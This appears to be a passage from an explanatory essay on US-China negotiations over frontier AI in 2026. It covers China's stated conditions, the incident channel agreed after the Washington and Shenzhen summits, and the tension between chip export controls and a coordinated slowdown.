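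Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's conditions. It said that negotiators should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and that the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies. It also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of abilities that could cause serious harm. A government that wanted only to delay could use these conditions to argue about definitions for years. Still, they leave more room for an agreement than Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause suggests.

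The country that is behind also has a reason to reject an equal freeze. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan partly because it would have stopped Soviet scientists before they had built a bomb. In the second game above, suppose a freeze would leave China permanently behind, reducing its payoff by 25. China would then get −25 if both countries held back and −20 if it raced alone, so it would race even though it believed AI was very dangerous. An agreement might have to let China catch up in some respects, or share the benefits of American AI, before China would accept it.

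### What came of the September talks

Before the talks, Center for American Progress proposed five results:

- an emergency line for AI incidents
- a definition of a genuine security threat
- a regular working group on pacing
- a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint presidential statement on the danger.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI the weekend before Xi visited Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After the summit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting planned for November. Berkowitz notes that they did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).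 Wu saw no major breakthroughs at the summit (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which uses "AI".

Bessent said on 11 November that he wanted the next round of talks with China to cover how the two countries could notify each other of risks and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects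 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

Bessent did announce one agreement afterwards, that a human should always be involved in a decision to launch a major military operation. This resembles the agreements states have found easiest to make, because generals have their own reasons to stay in command and neither country has to slow its research. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

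So far the talks have put the governments in contact but have not limited frontier AI development. A working channel could still make a later agreement easier, because a country that reports an accident honestly gives its rival some reason to believe its other statements. But the channel would do little to show whether either country was secretly training a larger model.

### Can the United States ask for cooperation while denying China chips?

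Amodei wants both a coordinated slowdown and strict chip controls. In a post about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it tightens the controls and keeps its lead in compute. One game-theoretic reason this might work is that China has less to lose by agreeing not to race if it cannot win.

Critics find the combination incoherent. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that it was self-defeating for the United States to try to beat China in an AI race, and that the two countries should cooperate instead. Chinese officials complain that the controls are meant to hold back their country's development. If they believe this, they will see a proposed limit on training as another attempt to hold China back, and will expect the United States to keep the controls whatever agreement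 they sign.

Chip controls therefore make both racing and an agreement less attractive to China, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The rule on renting chips took effect in November on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which shows only that controls and modest talks can coexist. This is weak evidence about whether controls could coexist with a serious limit on AI, which would require China to admit inspectors and trust the United States not to exploit what the inspectors learned.

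The two policies are consistent if the United States uses the controls to bargain. It could offer to relax them in stages as China accepted verified limits, and restore them if China cheated. But if the United States had already slowed down on its own, as Parrack suggests it could, this offer would be risky, because it would be relying on the same controls to protect its lead. The offer may also be losing value. If Chinese companies are already declining to buy the H200, the United States would have to offer better chips, and those will be worth less to China as Chinese chips improve.
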